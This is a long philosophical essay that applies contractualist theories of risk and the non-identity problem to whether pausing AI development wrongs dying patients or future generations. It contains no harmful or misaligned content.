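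Suppose first that everyone who survives will live for the same number of years, L, as they might if AI could reverse ageing. A pause reduces the patient's chance of living that long from 0.9c to zero, so she loses an expected 0.9cL years.

A healthy young person has a 90% chance of the long life without a pause. With a pause, she has a 0.1% chance of dying of something else during the two years and then faces the 5% risk, so her chance is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 94.9%. She therefore loses about 0.049L if there is no pause. The patient has the stronger complaint if 0.9c is greater than 0.049, that is, if c is above about 5.5%.

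Now suppose that AI produces ordinary cures without reversing ageing. The patient would gain 15 years, and the young person could lose 60. A pause would take an expected 13.5c years from the patient, and not pausing would take an expected 2.9 years or so from the young person. The patient's complaint is stronger only if c is above about 22%. If we accepted the full cup view, a patient of sixty would gain only ten years that mattered, and the threshold would rise to about 33%.

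The thresholds change a great deal with the risk estimates.

| Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Lowest c at which the patient's complaint is stronger, if both would live equally long | The same, if she would gain 15 years and the young person could lose 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 45% | 9.9% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | None: even a certain cure would not be enough |

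A pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 45% removes as many percentage points as one that lowers it from 10% to 5%, but the patient needs a much better chance of a cure in the first case before the pause is worse for her. At a 50% risk, a cure is worth only about half as much to her as it would be with no risk, because she may not live to enjoy it. This would matter less if the catastrophe came many years after her cure.

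To estimate c for the woman with eighteen months to live, suppose new models have a 20% chance of finding a promising treatment within six months. If they find one, suppose she has a 25% chance of getting it in the year she has left, and it then has a 20% chance of curing her. This makes c 1%, well below the 5.5% threshold. An optimist might put the three chances at 50%, 80% and 60%, which would make c 24%, above both thresholds. The optimist's 80% chance that she gets the treatment in time is the hardest of these figures to defend, because of how long trials now take.

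The low threshold of 5.5% also assumes that the patient would gain as many years as the young person. A cure for one disease is easier to imagine within eighteen months than a treatment that reverses ageing. If the pause deprives her only of an ordinary cure, she loses fewer years, and the threshold is nearer 22%. She could reply that an ordinary cure might keep her alive until doctors could reverse ageing, and so give her far more than 15 years.

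Her complaint is weaker still if she has some chance of a cure during the pause. Suppose her chance of a cure is 10% at full speed and 6% with a pause, since ordinary research and existing AI could still produce one. After allowing for the risk of catastrophe in each case, the pause lowers her chance of survival from 9% to 5.7%. She loses 3.3 percentage points, less than the 4.9 points the young person would lose without the pause, even though her 10% chance of a cure at full speed is well above the original threshold.

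In these comparisons, we judge complaints by each person's prospects. If we judge them by outcomes instead, Curran's discount shrinks the patients' complaints too, because the arrival of cures depends partly on things that affect all patients at once, such as whether the new models are good enough and whether regulators allow shorter trials.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that new models would speed up medicine enough to save at least one patient who will otherwise die during the pause. After we allow for the 10% risk of catastrophe, that patient's complaint has 18% of its full strength. The thresholds of 5.5% and 22% still apply, but c is now the chance that a cure would save anyone in time, rather than a particular woman. At 20%, the patient's complaint is stronger than the young person's if everyone would live equally long, and slightly weaker if the patient would gain 15 years and the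 young person could lose 60.

If we also count people who would die in the 2030s because cures came two years late, someone is much more likely to die because of the pause, and the discount shrinks. But many of those people are well today, and a patient who is dying now cannot complain on their behalf.

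## What people not yet born could object to

Most of the people whom advanced AI could affect have not been born yet, and contractualists treat three possible outcomes for them very differently. AI could kill everyone, in which case they will never be born. It could leave survivors in a much worse world, which later generations would have to live in. Or it could go well, in which case a pause would have made those generations wait for its benefits too.

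### If AI kills everyone

Scanlon thinks we can wrong anyone who has lived, is living or will actually live. A woman who would have been born in 2100 if AI had not killed everyone first is none of these, and philosophers call her a merely possible person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extinction would leave no future person with standing to reject a principle of ignoring the risk.

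Few of us believe that a couple who decide against a third child because they are tired face an objection far stronger than their own reason. But they would if merely possible people could complain about not being born, because the child would miss an entire life. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, in a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

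In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who later wrote the book *What we owe to future people* (2024), considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong:

- it would prevent a vast number of people from being born;
- it would end rational life and civilisation;
- it would make existing people suffer or die early;
- it would cause existing people psychological trauma.

"What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can object to extinction only because existing people would suffer, die or be traumatised. The trauma might include despair at learning that nobody will come after them or finish their work. People who are never born don't exist to object, and the end of civilisation is an impersonal loss, which contractualism doesn't count. On this view, if everyone freely and contentedly decided not to have children, humanity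 would die out without anyone being wronged.

On this view, the complaints against an AI catastrophe would come from the people it killed or terrified, and the generations who never lived because of it would add no complaints of their own.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think this gives up too much. They reply to Finneron-Burns and to Frick, who takes a similar view, and argue that contractualism itself allows us to give weight to the interests of merely possible people. If they are right, anyone who leaves these people out needs a further argument, and the case of the tired couple provides one.

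In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard also consider whether the dead could have a complaint. On the view they call the Unfinished Business Account, some people make great sacrifices, beyond what duty requires, so that others can achieve a greater good, and we wrong them if we then fail to promote that good. A volunteer who risked her health in an early vaccine trial for the sake of later generations could complain if we let humanity die out. Finneron-Burns doubts that this gives us a duty to prevent extinction. Even if it does, having one's sacrifice wasted seems a much smaller loss than the years of life that the dying woman or the girl next door could lose.

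In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit proposes a more radical change. He would drop Scanlon's rule that only personal reasons count, and let living people reject a principle because it would make things go much worse. People alive today could then object to extinction because of all the lives it would prevent. This would greatly strengthen the case for a pause, but Scanlon has been reluctant to give up the rule. Without it, the dying woman's claim would again have to be weighed against the overall value of an outcome, which contractualism was meant to prevent.

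A contractualist can keep the rule and still care about humanity's future, because Scanlon never claimed that what we owe to each other is the whole of morality. He thinks, for example, that we have reason to relieve animals' pain, even though animals cannot reject principles. Parfit points out that an act could then be wrong in Scanlon's sense but justified because it prevented something much worse. A government might defend a pause this way, but it would be admitting that the dying woman could reasonably reject it.

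### If AI leaves survivors in a worse world

Suppose instead that a small group uses AI to take power and can never be removed. A man born in 2060 grows up poor and under constant surveillance. He exists, so he has the standing that the woman of 2100 lacked. Can he complain that governments in the 2020s refused to pause?

A pause would have changed who was born as well as how AI developed. Engineers would have taken other jobs in other cities and met different partners. Couples who met anyway would have conceived a month earlier or later, and so had different children. Those children would have married different people in turn. By 2060, hardly anyone being born would also have been born without the pause. The man's parents would probably never have met, or never have been born. His life is hard but still worth living, and a pause would have given better lives to other people rather than to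 him.

This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Curran sets it aside in her argument about Arthur's ten patients, but anyone who defends a pause by appealing to later generations has to address it.

*Risking Future Generations* (Kumar, 2018) discusses a case of Parfit's that resembles reckless AI development. A community buries nuclear waste to raise its standard of living slightly over the next century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which kills them at about forty. All of them were born after the release, and none of them would have existed if the community had chosen a safer policy. It still seems that the community wronged them.

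Kumar defends this intuition by considering how putting people at risk wrongs them. If a driver speeds past while you are teaching your child to ride a bicycle, the driver wrongs you both even if neither of you is hurt. You can complain because a principle permitting such driving is unacceptable from the standpoint of a person near the road, whoever that is.

He thinks risk itself is general in the same way. I work out my chance of going bald before fifty by choosing a group of men like me in relevant respects and seeing what share of them go bald. We work out the risk that today's decisions pose to people in 2060 by considering "people who will live then", whoever they turn out to be. The man can complain because he turns out to occupy that standpoint.

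The man might be glad to be alive and so unable to regret what we did. Kumar accepts this, but thinks it doesn't excuse us. The man can be glad of our decision when he looks back at how his own life came about, but to judge whether it was permissible, he has to consider what we could expect it to do to people in his position. So he may blame us for our choice even though he can't wholly wish we had made a different one.

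Scanlon has leaned the same way. *Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024) quotes a remark in which he suggests that people who live in very bad conditions because of a policy may have an objection even if they would not have existed without it. He adds that he does not have "a worked-out view of the matter".

### Objections to Kumar's reply

Standpoints are most useful when we don't know whom our actions will affect. Gibb (2016) argues in *Relational Contractualism and Future Persons* that the non-identity problem does not come from this ignorance. We may not know who will live in the bad future, but we do know that they would not have lived in the better one.

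Martin shows why this matters with a medical example. A health service can fund only one of two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B but is more expensive. They suit patients with different medical characteristics, so nobody who could benefit from B could benefit from A. A patient who can be treated only with B badly wants the service to fund it, even though B looks like the worse choice if we think only about "the future patient". It would be absurd to object to B on the B patient's behalf on the grounds that other patients would do better on A.

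Martin concludes that we must describe a standpoint narrowly enough to capture the reasons of the people in it. An accurate description of the standpoint of the man born in 2060 includes the fact that he would not exist if governments had paused.

Kumar judges principles by people's prospects, but this doesn't seem to rescue his reply. When we don't know which treatment suits which patient, "the future patient" is a good standpoint because there is a real person who, for all we know, might need either treatment. Martin points out that nobody is in this position in non-identity cases. There is no particular person who, for all we know, might live either in the world with the pause or in the world without it.

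Francis raised much the same objection to the complaint of "the person who dies" in a lottery. So supporters of a pause who use that objection against the patients can't easily rely on Kumar.

Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, thinks Kumar is half right. In his example, a woman called Wilma has a raised risk of conceiving a blind child. She could remove the extra risk by taking a daily pill for two months before conceiving, but she doesn't because she finds it inconvenient. Her daughter Pebbles is born blind and is happy to be alive. Katz thinks contractualists can call Wilma's choice wrong, because a principle permitting it is unacceptable from the standpoint of future children. It is much less clear that Wilma wronged Pebbles, who would never have existed if Wilma had taken the pills.

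Katz and Kumar both hold that an act can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody. Katz imagines a man who drives home drunk on a road where Bill might have been driving, had he not stayed at home. The drunk driver acts wrongly, though he does not wrong Bill. Kumar takes a similar view of a standpoint that nobody ends up occupying. If we bury the waste and no one is alive when the earthquake comes, we have still acted wrongly, but no one can claim to have been wronged.

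Katz finds support in Scanlon's work for two readings of contractualism. If it is an account of which acts are wrong in general, we can give Kumar's answer. If it is an account only of when we wrong a particular person, a policy may be permissible as long as everyone born under it will have a life worth living.

Even on the reading that suits Kumar, his answer does not cover the woman who would have been born in 2100. People in 2100 will have reason to want food and freedom, but Kumar does not count an interest in existing among the interests that make up a standpoint, so extinction gives no grounds for objection from that standpoint. Zameska gives priority to standpoints that someone certainly occupies, which would weaken any such objection further.

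### Complaints without comparison

Another reply bases the man's objection on how his life actually goes, without comparing it with anything else. Martin's companion paper, *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem* (2024), discusses several versions of this reply. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that people need certain basic things to flourish, such as food, shelter, education and security, and that someone can object if our policy leaves him without them, even though he would not exist without that policy. Suikkanen similarly bases the complaints of people harmed by climate change on what they actually suffer, such as heatstroke or malaria.

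Martin objects that the policy also caused everything good in the man's life. If we counted only the bad, we could hardly ever have children, since every life contains some pain. If we also count the good, a person whose life is good on the whole seems to have no complaint. Wallace could say that nothing makes up for the lack of certain basic things, but Martin worries that this assumes people are entitled to them, which is what the contractualist was supposed to show. She accepts a complaint about well-being only when a person's life is bad for him overall.

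An AI regime that kept people in permanent terror might meet this demanding standard, but one that only left them poorer and less free would not. That is hard to believe. If we could spare later generations such a life with little sacrifice, the fact that they were lucky to exist would be a strange defence for not doing so.

### If AI goes well

A pause could also harm people born later. Suppose a woman dies in 2060 of a disease that researchers cure in 2061 but would have cured in 2059 without the pause. If she was conceived after the pause began, she probably owes her existence to it, just as the man owes his to full speed. If Kumar is right, then, both have a complaint, and if Martin is right, neither does, provided their lives were good overall. Supporters of a pause cannot use standpoints to count the objections of a bad future's victims and then use the non-identity problem to dismiss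 those of later patients.

The complaints need not be equally strong. A two-year delay would do little harm to most later people, though a few would die because of it, while everyone born under a permanent regime would suffer from it for life. Suppose life under the regime is half as good as an ordinary eighty-year life, which is like losing forty years. If a pause made the regime five percentage points less likely, each later person would lose an expected two years if AI development continued at full speed. Someone dying today who would gain fifteen years from a cure would have a stronger complaint only if the pause reduced her chance of survival by more than about 13 points. Judging complaints by actual outcomes instead of expected losses would make little difference, because the regime would rule everyone or no one.

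### How much rests on people already alive

The non-identity problem also applies to children who will be born in the next few years, because their conception may depend on whether governments pause AI development. The table shows who could object to that decision.

| Person | If standpoints are enough, as Kumar thinks | If the complaint must be a particular person's own, as Martin thinks |
|---|---|---|
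| Alive or already conceived when governments decide | Can complain | Can complain |
| Conceived later and killed in an AI catastrophe | Can complain | Only if her life was bad overall |
| Conceived later and living in a bad future | Can complain | Only if his life is bad overall |
| Conceived later and dying because a pause delayed a cure | Can complain | Only if her life was bad overall |
| Never born because of extinction | Cannot complain | Cannot complain |

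On Martin's view, a girl conceived next year could not complain about today's refusal to pause, even if AI killed her when she was five. But a community buries nuclear waste once, whereas companies train new AI models every year. When the girl is two, they will decide whether to go on, and she will exist whatever they choose. Under Frick's decomposition test, they must justify that stage to her as she is at that point. She can therefore object if they continue, but not to the decision governments made before she was conceived. Her objection helps her only if the catastrophe can still be prevented by then.

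The case for a pause today also depends more on the unborn when the danger is further off, because people alive now would lose fewer years to it. A newborn who can expect to live to eighty would lose seventy-five years in a catastrophe five years from now, but only twenty in one that came when she was sixty. If a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, she loses an expected 3.75 years without it in the first case and one year in the second. A patient who would gain fifteen years from a cure has a stronger complaint than the newborn only if the pause lowers the patient's chance of survival by more than 25 percentage points in the first case, or more than about 7 in the second.

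If the danger is as close as Amodei and many others fear, supporters of a pause don't need to appeal to the objections of people not yet born, because children already alive have nearly as much to lose. They do need Kumar's reply if the danger is sixty years away, since most of the people who would then have a whole life to lose have not yet been conceived.

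## Whether it matters that the people dying can be identified

Suppose forty patients have the same fatal disease. Without a pause, AI would find a drug that could help only one of them, with an 80% chance of saving her life. If doctors know which patient it is, a pause lowers her chance of survival by 80 percentage points, and she has the strongest complaint on the ex ante version. If they don't know, each of the forty loses two points, and a healthy person who would gain five points of safety from the pause has a stronger complaint than any of them. The expected number of deaths from the pause is the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the doctors know whom the drug could help.

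Many people care more about saving identified lives than unidentified ones, but Rüger doubts that this psychological fact has any moral relevance. For ex ante contractualists, a name matters only when it comes with information that changes a person's chances. We know who the dying woman is and that she is dying, but we usually don't know that a pause would deprive her of a cure. We could easily list the victims of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, since they would include everybody alive, but we are unsure whether anyone will die that way. In the case of the forty patients, we are unsure who will die.

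### The vaccine with the lost test results

Vaccine 3 in the Mass Vaccination case is certain to fail 1,000 known children. Rüger imagines that doctors have tested all one million children and found exactly 1,000 with the genotype that makes the vaccine useless. But their computer system broke down before they could tell anyone the results, so they can no longer match the positive results to particular children.

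Rüger thinks losing the names changes nothing important. Exactly 1,000 children will still die, and the vaccine was never going to work for them. Yet as far as anyone knows, each child's risk of death is now 0.1%, the same as under Vaccine 2. Ex ante contractualists must therefore permit Vaccine 3 once the names are lost, even though they ruled it out before.

We can add a second vaccine of the same kind, which would fail a different 1,000 unknown children. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick one at random. Before we use it, technicians recover its records and we learn whom it will fail. Ex ante contractualists would have to switch to the other vaccine, because 1,000 named children now face certain death under the one we picked, while each child's risk under the other is still tiny. Rüger objects that switching would amount to an unnecessary second lottery. It would favour one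 group of children merely because we had found out who they were.

Frick considers a similar case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks we may give the vaccine without testing, because we can tell each child that there are justifiable limits to what we can spend on learning more about her, and that given what we know, the vaccine will very probably help her. Rüger replies that if we may go without a test because it is expensive, we must also be allowed to go without one because it is impossible, so Frick has to accept giving the vaccine in the case where the results are lost.

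Frick's answer at least seems to prevent officials from staying ignorant on purpose. Suppose a new AI model would certainly find a drug in time to save the 2% of a million patients who carry a particular gene variant, and a pause would delay the drug until it was too late for them. If nobody is tested, the pause lowers each patient's chance of being saved by two percentage points. Testing would identify the 20,000 patients who would lose their entire chance. Since genetic tests are cheap, a government could not refuse to test and then claim not to know who those patients are.

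But this safeguard would rarely help patients in a real pause. Nobody can test for the right variant until researchers have found the drug, and the pause would delay that discovery. So the government would have no way of knowing whom it was harming.

### The villain and the glass boxes

Rüger makes the same point with another case, which doesn't involve medicine. A villain has put 26 hostages, from Ann to Zeta, in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box is ordinary glass and the other 25 are extra-heavy glass. We have to choose whether he fires at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25. The heavy glass will deflect the bullets but crack, and the debris will permanently disfigure the people inside, lowering each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we refuse to choose, he will kill everyone.

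Contractualists would spare Zeta. She stands to lose 10 and each of the others only 0.5, and nobody may add up the smaller losses.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither we nor the hostages know who is in the one made of ordinary glass. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, so we can work out each one's expected well-being:

- if the villain fires at the ordinary box, 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62;
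- if he fires at the other 25, 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52.

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain fires at the ordinary box, so by the ex ante Pareto principle we should let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter. We know we are choosing to sacrifice the person in the ordinary box, and we would have saved her if we could see her face.

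The result also depends on how many hostages there are. With 20 people behind heavy glass, the two options would be equally good for everyone. With fewer, we should spare the person in the ordinary box, and with more, we should sacrifice that person, although nobody's injury is any worse. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating" because a larger group makes each member less likely to be the victim and so improves each one's prospects. To Rüger, this looks like the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid, since many minor injuries outweigh a death even though no single person suffers them all.

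Frick cannot avoid this conclusion by appealing to the total loss of well-being, as he does when a very large number of miners are at risk. The 25 disfigured hostages would lose 12.5 units of well-being between them, and the person in the ordinary box would lose 10, so killing also results in the smaller total loss.

The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger that Frick could deny that firing at the ordinary box is in every hostage's interest, since someone is already in it. Rüger answers that Frick can't say this, because it was also already settled which children had the genotype when the doctors lost their results. Frick's argument for rescuing Jones from the mineshaft doesn't help either. Jones comes first because his claim is stronger than anyone else's, whereas all 26 hostages have equal claims when the boxes are opaque.

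If Rüger is right, patients who carry the gene variant should not have weaker complaints just because nobody has tested them. But his argument does little for the possible victims of an AI catastrophe, because the ordinary box certainly has someone in it. The amended ex post version he prefers would still discount those victims' complaints, because it takes into account how likely the deaths are.

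### When to measure a person's prospects

How a pause affects a person's chance of survival can change if he falls ill. Suppose a healthy man of thirty has a 1 in 200 chance of getting a fatal disease in the first year of a two-year pause, and that AI development at full speed would give him a 20% chance of a cure if he got it. When the pause begins, the possible loss of a cure lowers his chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point, while the added safety raises it by five points, so he has good reason to want the pause. If he is ill a year later, the pause has lowered his chance of a cure by 20 points.

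As Suikkanen describes ex ante contractualism, people assess a principle before anyone has adopted it, when nobody expects to be the unlucky one. Ex ante contractualists can therefore agree to a principle of saving a hundred people from paralysis rather than one person from death, because each of us is more likely to be among the hundred than to be the one. By the same reasoning, almost everyone would agree in advance to a principle that permits AI pauses.

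Frick measures people's prospects at the time we act, so he does not discount Jones's death once Jones is trapped. His decomposition test, which ruled out the forced medical experiments, also measures prospects at each stage of a policy.

Steuwer illustrates the test with a possibly untrue story about an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War. Pilots there had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed at home. Before the draw, each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled to one in two, but the base rejected the plan. Under the decomposition test, that was the right decision, because after the draw the commanders would have had to send men to certain death.

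A government can also lift a pause at any time, so if the man falls ill after a year, it has to justify the second year to him as he is now. But he can then complain only about what he would gain if the pause ended. Companies cannot instantly make up a year of lost research, so ending the pause might raise his chance of a cure by only two points. If the second year lowers a healthy woman's risk by 2.5 points, her complaint against ending the pause is stronger than his against continuing it.

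The man therefore loses 20 points in total but never has a strong complaint. He was healthy and wanted the pause when it began, and by the time he is ill, ending it would no longer help him much. A woman with the same disease who fell ill the day before the pause began could object to losing the full 20 points. It is hard to believe that a day's difference in their diagnoses should matter so much.

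His position would be different if companies had a finished model waiting for release. Ending the pause could then restore most of what he had lost, so he would have a strong complaint against continuing it. Bostrom would prefer to pause at this point, when developers have a system ready to test. A pause may be more useful then, but the government would have to justify continuing it to every new patient whom the finished model could save.

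### Real chance and ignorance

Steuwer agrees with Rüger that not knowing a victim's name is no reason to discount their complaint, but keeps the ex ante approach. What Steuwer calls objective ex ante contractualism discounts a complaint for real chance, meaning that the outcome is still open, but not for our ignorance of who the victim is.

In Dust, another of Steuwer's Californian cases, the government must again choose between a man in Florida losing his leg and 40 million Californians being put in danger. This time the danger is a dust cloud that will kill exactly one of them, the only Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is. If we consider each Californian by name, each has a one in 40 million chance of dying. But "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to one particular person, who is certain to die if the government releases the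 dust. Steuwer counts that person's complaint in full, so the government should choose the outcome in which the man in Florida loses his leg.

In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim at random, so it is not yet settled who will die. Steuwer therefore discounts every Californian's complaint and would permit the wheel.

To defend this distinction, Steuwer imagines the president apologising to the victim. The president could address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name, or "the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever he or she may be". Either way she is speaking to one particular person, even if she doesn't know who it is. If she addresses whoever the wheel is going to kill, she isn't yet speaking to anyone in particular. Contractualists ask whether we could justify an act to each person, not whether we can find that person and talk to them, so Steuwer thinks it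 doesn't matter whether we know the victim's name.

People whose fate we have already settled also seem to have a stronger complaint. Steuwer takes this idea from the philosopher John Broome, who observes that someone who loses a lottery has a weaker complaint if they could have won. Steuwer calls people "luckless" if they had a real chance of escaping harm and "doomed" if they never had one.

This distinction matters in the example of the million patients. A pause denies them a drug that would save 2% of them, but it also lowers everyone else's risk of dying in a catastrophe by five percentage points. The table shows who has the strongest complaint, assuming the drug would certainly arrive in time without a pause.

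| Whom the drug would save | Frick's ex ante version | Steuwer's version | Ex post version with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a gene variant, and we know who has it | A patient | A patient | A patient |
| Patients with a gene variant, and we don't know who has it | A healthy person | A patient | A patient |
| A random 2%, with a separate real chance for each patient | A healthy person | A healthy person | A patient |

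Steuwer accepts that the biological mechanism can make this much difference, because it determines whether the victims are doomed or luckless. Officials often won't know the mechanism for certain, but they may have evidence about which kind of case they face.

Steuwer also warns that treating patients as if they all had the same prospects can hide a conflict between them. Suppose a doctor must give two unconscious patients the same treatment. She knows they have different diseases but not which patient has which. She also knows that whatever she does will help one at the other's expense, even though the two seem to have the same interests when she considers each by name. Officials would make a similar mistake if they thought of a pause as a two-point loss for every patient when they knew that some patients would lose everything and others nothing.

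### Is an AI catastrophe a matter of chance?

Steuwer argues that there can be real chance, and that victims need not all be doomed, even if the laws of physics already determine everything that will happen. This is because chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Even if we knew the entire history of people and everyday objects, we could not predict the next presidential election, so its outcome is open at the level at which people make decisions. Similarly, the 50% chance of heads is real before someone tosses a coin, but once the coin has landed under their hand, the 50% reflects only our ignorance.

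The danger from AI seems to be partly undetermined and partly determined but unknown. Companies and governments have yet to make many of the decisions that affect it, as Amodei emphasises, and training a model involves random steps that might lead to different results if a company trained it again. But it may already be true, though nobody has discovered it, that today's methods cannot control systems more capable than people. Similarly, when a company has trained a model but not yet released it, any dangerous tendencies the model has are already there, and testers are trying to find them.

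Suppose it is already settled whether going at full speed will kill everyone or no one. If it will kill everyone, the healthy ten-year-old next door to the dying woman has a full complaint of death, and has more years to lose than the woman. If it will kill no one, the child has no such complaint. So if we may discount complaints only for real chance, we can't say how strong the child's complaint is until we know which outcome is settled.

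Dust does not raise this problem, because there we know that someone is doomed, just not who. Steuwer wants contractualism to guide decisions on the evidence people have, so the natural way to extend the approach to AI is to weigh the two possibilities by how likely the evidence makes them. If the evidence suggests that a pause lowers the risk by five percentage points, the girl's complaint has a twentieth of its full strength, as it does on Frick's version.

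The girl could object that this is unfair. We give a patient's complaint full weight even when we don't know who has the gene variant, but we discount hers because we don't know whether AI is deadly. A defender of Steuwer could answer that in the gene case someone will certainly die because of the pause, and we owe that person a justification, whereas AI may kill no one. This answer helps the patients only if we are confident that AI would produce the cure. If we don't know whether new models can cure anyone, we have to discount the patients' complaints in the same way as the girl's.

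### Complaints about living under a risk

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, who defends the ex post version, gives an example in which ignoring the victim seems especially callous. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, which is certain to seriously injure one of them. Only you can remove it, but doing so would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer's 1% risk of the injury is only a tenth as bad as your pneumonia, so on the ex ante version you may leave the mine in place.

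Suikkanen wants to avoid this result without forbidding every activity that is likely to kill someone. His proposal, "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism, counts in full the harm people actually suffer and adds a complaint about the risks they had to live with. If a man plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can object to being put in danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and if it does, he can also object to his death. Suikkanen adds these complaints together only because they belong to one person.

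In Mass Vaccination, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 can complain both of dying and of having faced a 0.1% risk of death. A child under Vaccine 1 can complain both of a paralysed leg and of having been certain to end up with one. If we give enough weight to risk, the child under Vaccine 1 has the stronger complaint, so we may choose Vaccine 2 while still counting the dead child's loss as a full death.

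This proposal helps the girl next door. If AI development continues at full speed, she will live in danger even if the catastrophe never comes, so her complaint about living in danger is certain. The fact that everyone would die together or not at all does not weaken it. The dying woman could complain about risk too, because a pause raises her chance of dying without a cure. If the woman loses only two points and the girl would lose five, the girl has the stronger complaint about risk.

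Suikkanen gives Jones a further complaint. People assure each other that they will help in an emergency, and if we leave Jones in the mine, we break that assurance. Suikkanen thinks this justifies rescuing him instead of making the mine safer if the safety work would save two of 100 other miners, but not if it would save 20,000 of a million. The dying woman has less reason than Jones to feel abandoned, because her doctors would still give her every existing treatment and the pause would withhold only help that nobody can yet provide.

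It is less clear why a million miners would outweigh Jones when a hundred would not, since each miner's risk rises by the same two points either way. Suikkanen answers that we must judge the general principle of always rescuing identified people, however much prevention we give up. Under that principle, each of us would face many avoidable dangers over a lifetime, and these would add up. Supporters of a pause can't use this argument in the same way, because AI could wipe out humanity only once. They would have to argue that five points of risk is serious enough by itself.

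Suikkanen doesn't specify how much weight risk should have. He argues that some weighting will produce the right verdicts on these cases, whatever they are. This protects his theory from counterexamples but makes it less useful to an undecided government. The girl may have the stronger claim if we give a lot of weight to living in danger, and the patients may if we give it little. Rüger complains that Frick's appeal to principles outside contractualism leaves the theory with too many free parameters, and the same complaint seems to apply here.

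### Defending the ex post version as it stands

Other philosophers think the ex post version needs less repair. Suikkanen lists Sune Holm among its defenders. Holm thinks it matters morally that someone is certain to be killed, even if nobody knows who. He also questions Frick's assumption that Clara, who takes Vaccine 2 alone, has no complaint if she dies. He suggests distinguishing a wrong decision from a wrong action. Clara's death may give her a full complaint about what we did, even if the small chance of it was no reason to decide differently. When a million children take the vaccine, we know beforehand that someone will have such a complaint, and that is a reason not to give them the vaccine.

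On this view, a government could reasonably decide to pause and still wrong a patient who died because of it. But if the pause was practically certain to kill somebody, the government could not treat her death as an unlikely accident.

Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when each person in a group of n faces a risk of about 1/n. If a pause lowers each patient's chance of survival by two percentage points, a group of 50 meets this standard. But if the patients' fates are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 will die because of the pause is only about 64%. Anyone who counts the victim's complaint in full only when a death is practically certain needs a much larger group. With 250 patients, the chance is over 99%.

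Steuwer argues that this dependence on the size of the group leads to absurd results. Suppose polluted water will cost every Californian a little finger unless officials add a chemical that gives each person an independent one in 40 million chance of dying. If the state government decides for everyone, there is about a 63% chance that someone will die, so the ex post version forbids the chemical. If each county decides for itself, the chance of a death in Santa Barbara County, with its 450,000 residents, is only slightly over 1%, which might be low enough for the county to go ahead. Every county of a similar size could do the same, and their residents would then face the same risk that the state was not allowed to impose.

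The same could happen with a pause. If an international treaty imposes a pause on a million patients, and each loses two percentage points of their chance of survival, anyone who dies because of it has a complaint at full strength. If towns with two such patients each imposed the same pause by separate votes, the chance of a death in any one town would be about 4%, and the strongest complaint there would be discounted by that probability. Each patient would lose the same two points either way, so it is hard to see why she should care whether a treaty or a town vote imposed the pause.

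## Whether the number of people at stake may count

If a pause lowers everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by five percentage points, as in the earlier illustration, it saves 400 million lives on average. Contractualists who compare people in pairs ignore this total, so they side with a patient who loses an 80% chance of survival because of the pause. Critics think a theory must be false if it lets a few patients outweigh a danger to billions.

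### Why critics want to add up complaints

Some readers of Rethink Priorities' essay on bednets replied in this spirit. One imagined that Mary will die of a rare disease unless we spend a billion dollars on curing her, about three dollars for each American. Nobody's complaint about losing three dollars comes close to Mary's, so contractualism seems to require spending the money. But a bednet also costs about three dollars, and a billion dollars' worth of nets could save tens of thousands of people from malaria. Ex ante contractualists would still cure Mary, because each of those people had only a small chance of dying. The reader concluded that contractualism turns a well-known bias, our greater concern for victims we can identify, into a basic moral principle.

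Another reader described two missiles, only one of which we can shoot down. The first will kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The second will kill 1,000 of the many people who live in large cities, but nobody knows which 1,000. Ex ante contractualists have to save Bob. Ex post contractualists can save the 1,000, because those deaths are certain. But ex post contractualists face a similar objection about AI, because they discount correlated risks so heavily.

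Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people are already committed to adding up small burdens, whatever theory they hold. They think one death is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. They also think it is better for five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches.

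In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) reaches the same conclusion in smaller steps. He argues that some number of mutilations is worse than one death, some larger number of lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on, through broken and sprained ankles, down to mild headaches. To break the chain, we would have to find a misfortune that is worse than any number of slightly lesser ones. Death is the obvious candidate, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross also points out that we sometimes raise speed limits for the convenience of many drivers, although a few people will die as a result.

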